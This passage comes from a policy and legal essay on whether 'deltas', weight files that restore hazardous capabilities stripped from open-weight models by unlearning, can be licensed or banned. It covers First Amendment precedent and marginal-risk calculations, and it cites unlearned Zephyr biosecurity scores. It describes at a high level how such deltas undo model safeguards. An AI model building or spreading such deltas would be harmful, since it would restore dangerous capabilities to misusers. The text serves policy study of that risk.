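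If officials miss a review deadline and the applicant may then publish, an overworked agency could allow the permanent release of a dangerous file, but if the applicant has to keep waiting, the deadline doesn't prevent delays. Licensing would also be manageable only if it were limited to files that the maker knows, or has good reason to suspect, restore a listed capability. About 200 new Qwen derivatives appear each day, so a 30-day review of all of them would leave 6,000 in the queue at any time, for that family of models alone.

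### Whether a delta is speech

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) distinguishes weights from the source code in *Bernstein* because people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. A second Lawfare article argues that the government may restrict weights for what they do because they generally express nothing. By contrast, a third argues that language models have a claim to be "pure speech" because developers build them out of human expression, though its author admits that this is contestable.

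Most of these arguments are weaker for a delta than for a full model, because a delta can't produce any text until someone adds it to a model. It is more like a lock-picking tool, and American law already bans distributing tools that defeat copy protection. In *Matthew Green v. DOJ*, Judge Pillard rejected a claim that the whole ban is unconstitutional. The two plaintiffs had dropped their arguments about their own work, so someone could still argue that a particular tool deserves protection.

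A researcher who posted a restoring delta could defend it as research and as speech. Safety researchers learn from deltas, as Zhong and Raghunathan did when they worked out what each developer had tried to remove, and publishing the file lets others check a claim that a safeguard failed. Some deltas are also small enough to print, and a law against publishing 13 numbers in a journal would look a lot like censorship. But even a short delta can be something people use rather than an opinion, like the combination to a safe. The researcher's paper is plainly speech, while the file is mostly a working part, so a rule that restricted the file but not the paper would be much easier to defend.

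The wording of the rule would also matter. A ban on deltas "about" viruses would invite the strictest judicial review because it would single out a subject. A ban on files that raise a model's score on a published test of hazardous ability would be easier to defend in court, though opponents would argue that the test only disguises the subject. Even under the milder standard in *Junger*, the government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would directly reduce it. That would be hard if anyone could get the same capability from a free download, so the constitutional question also depends on marginal risk.

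### The marginal risk of a restoring delta

NTIA designed its test for whole models, but it works for a delta if the comparison is set out fully:

marginal risk = expected harm if the delta is public − expected harm if it stays private

If the base model is already public with its hazardous capability intact, the unlearning delta is redundant and adds practically no risk. A newly trained delta needs a closer look, because its maker may have added knowledge that the base model never had. The right comparison is with the base model, not the unlearned one. For example, a delta that raised the unlearned Zephyr's biosecurity score from 31% to 60% would still leave it below the original Zephyr's score of almost 64%.

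When only an edited model is public, the effect of publishing a delta that restores the hazardous capability depends on who could get that capability without it. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse the capability and 50 of them could train a restoring delta themselves. Publishing the delta raises the number with access from 50 to 1,000. If another open-weight model already has the capability, all 1,000 already have access, and publishing the delta adds no one. If the missing knowledge came from unpublished research that none of them could obtain, publishing the delta raises the number from zero to 1,000.

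These counts overstate the difference in harm. The 50 who can train a delta are probably also better at using the capabilities it restores, so they may account for much of the danger. This applies more to biology than to hacking, where the restored model may carry out most of an attack itself.

The risk calculation also has to include deltas that developers intend to keep private. If a company releases an unlearned model and keeps the delta, anyone who steals the delta could combine it with the public weights to restore the hazardous capabilities. If the company puts the chance of theft at 5% over the model's useful life, it should add 5% of the harm from a public restored model to the risk of releasing the unlearned one.
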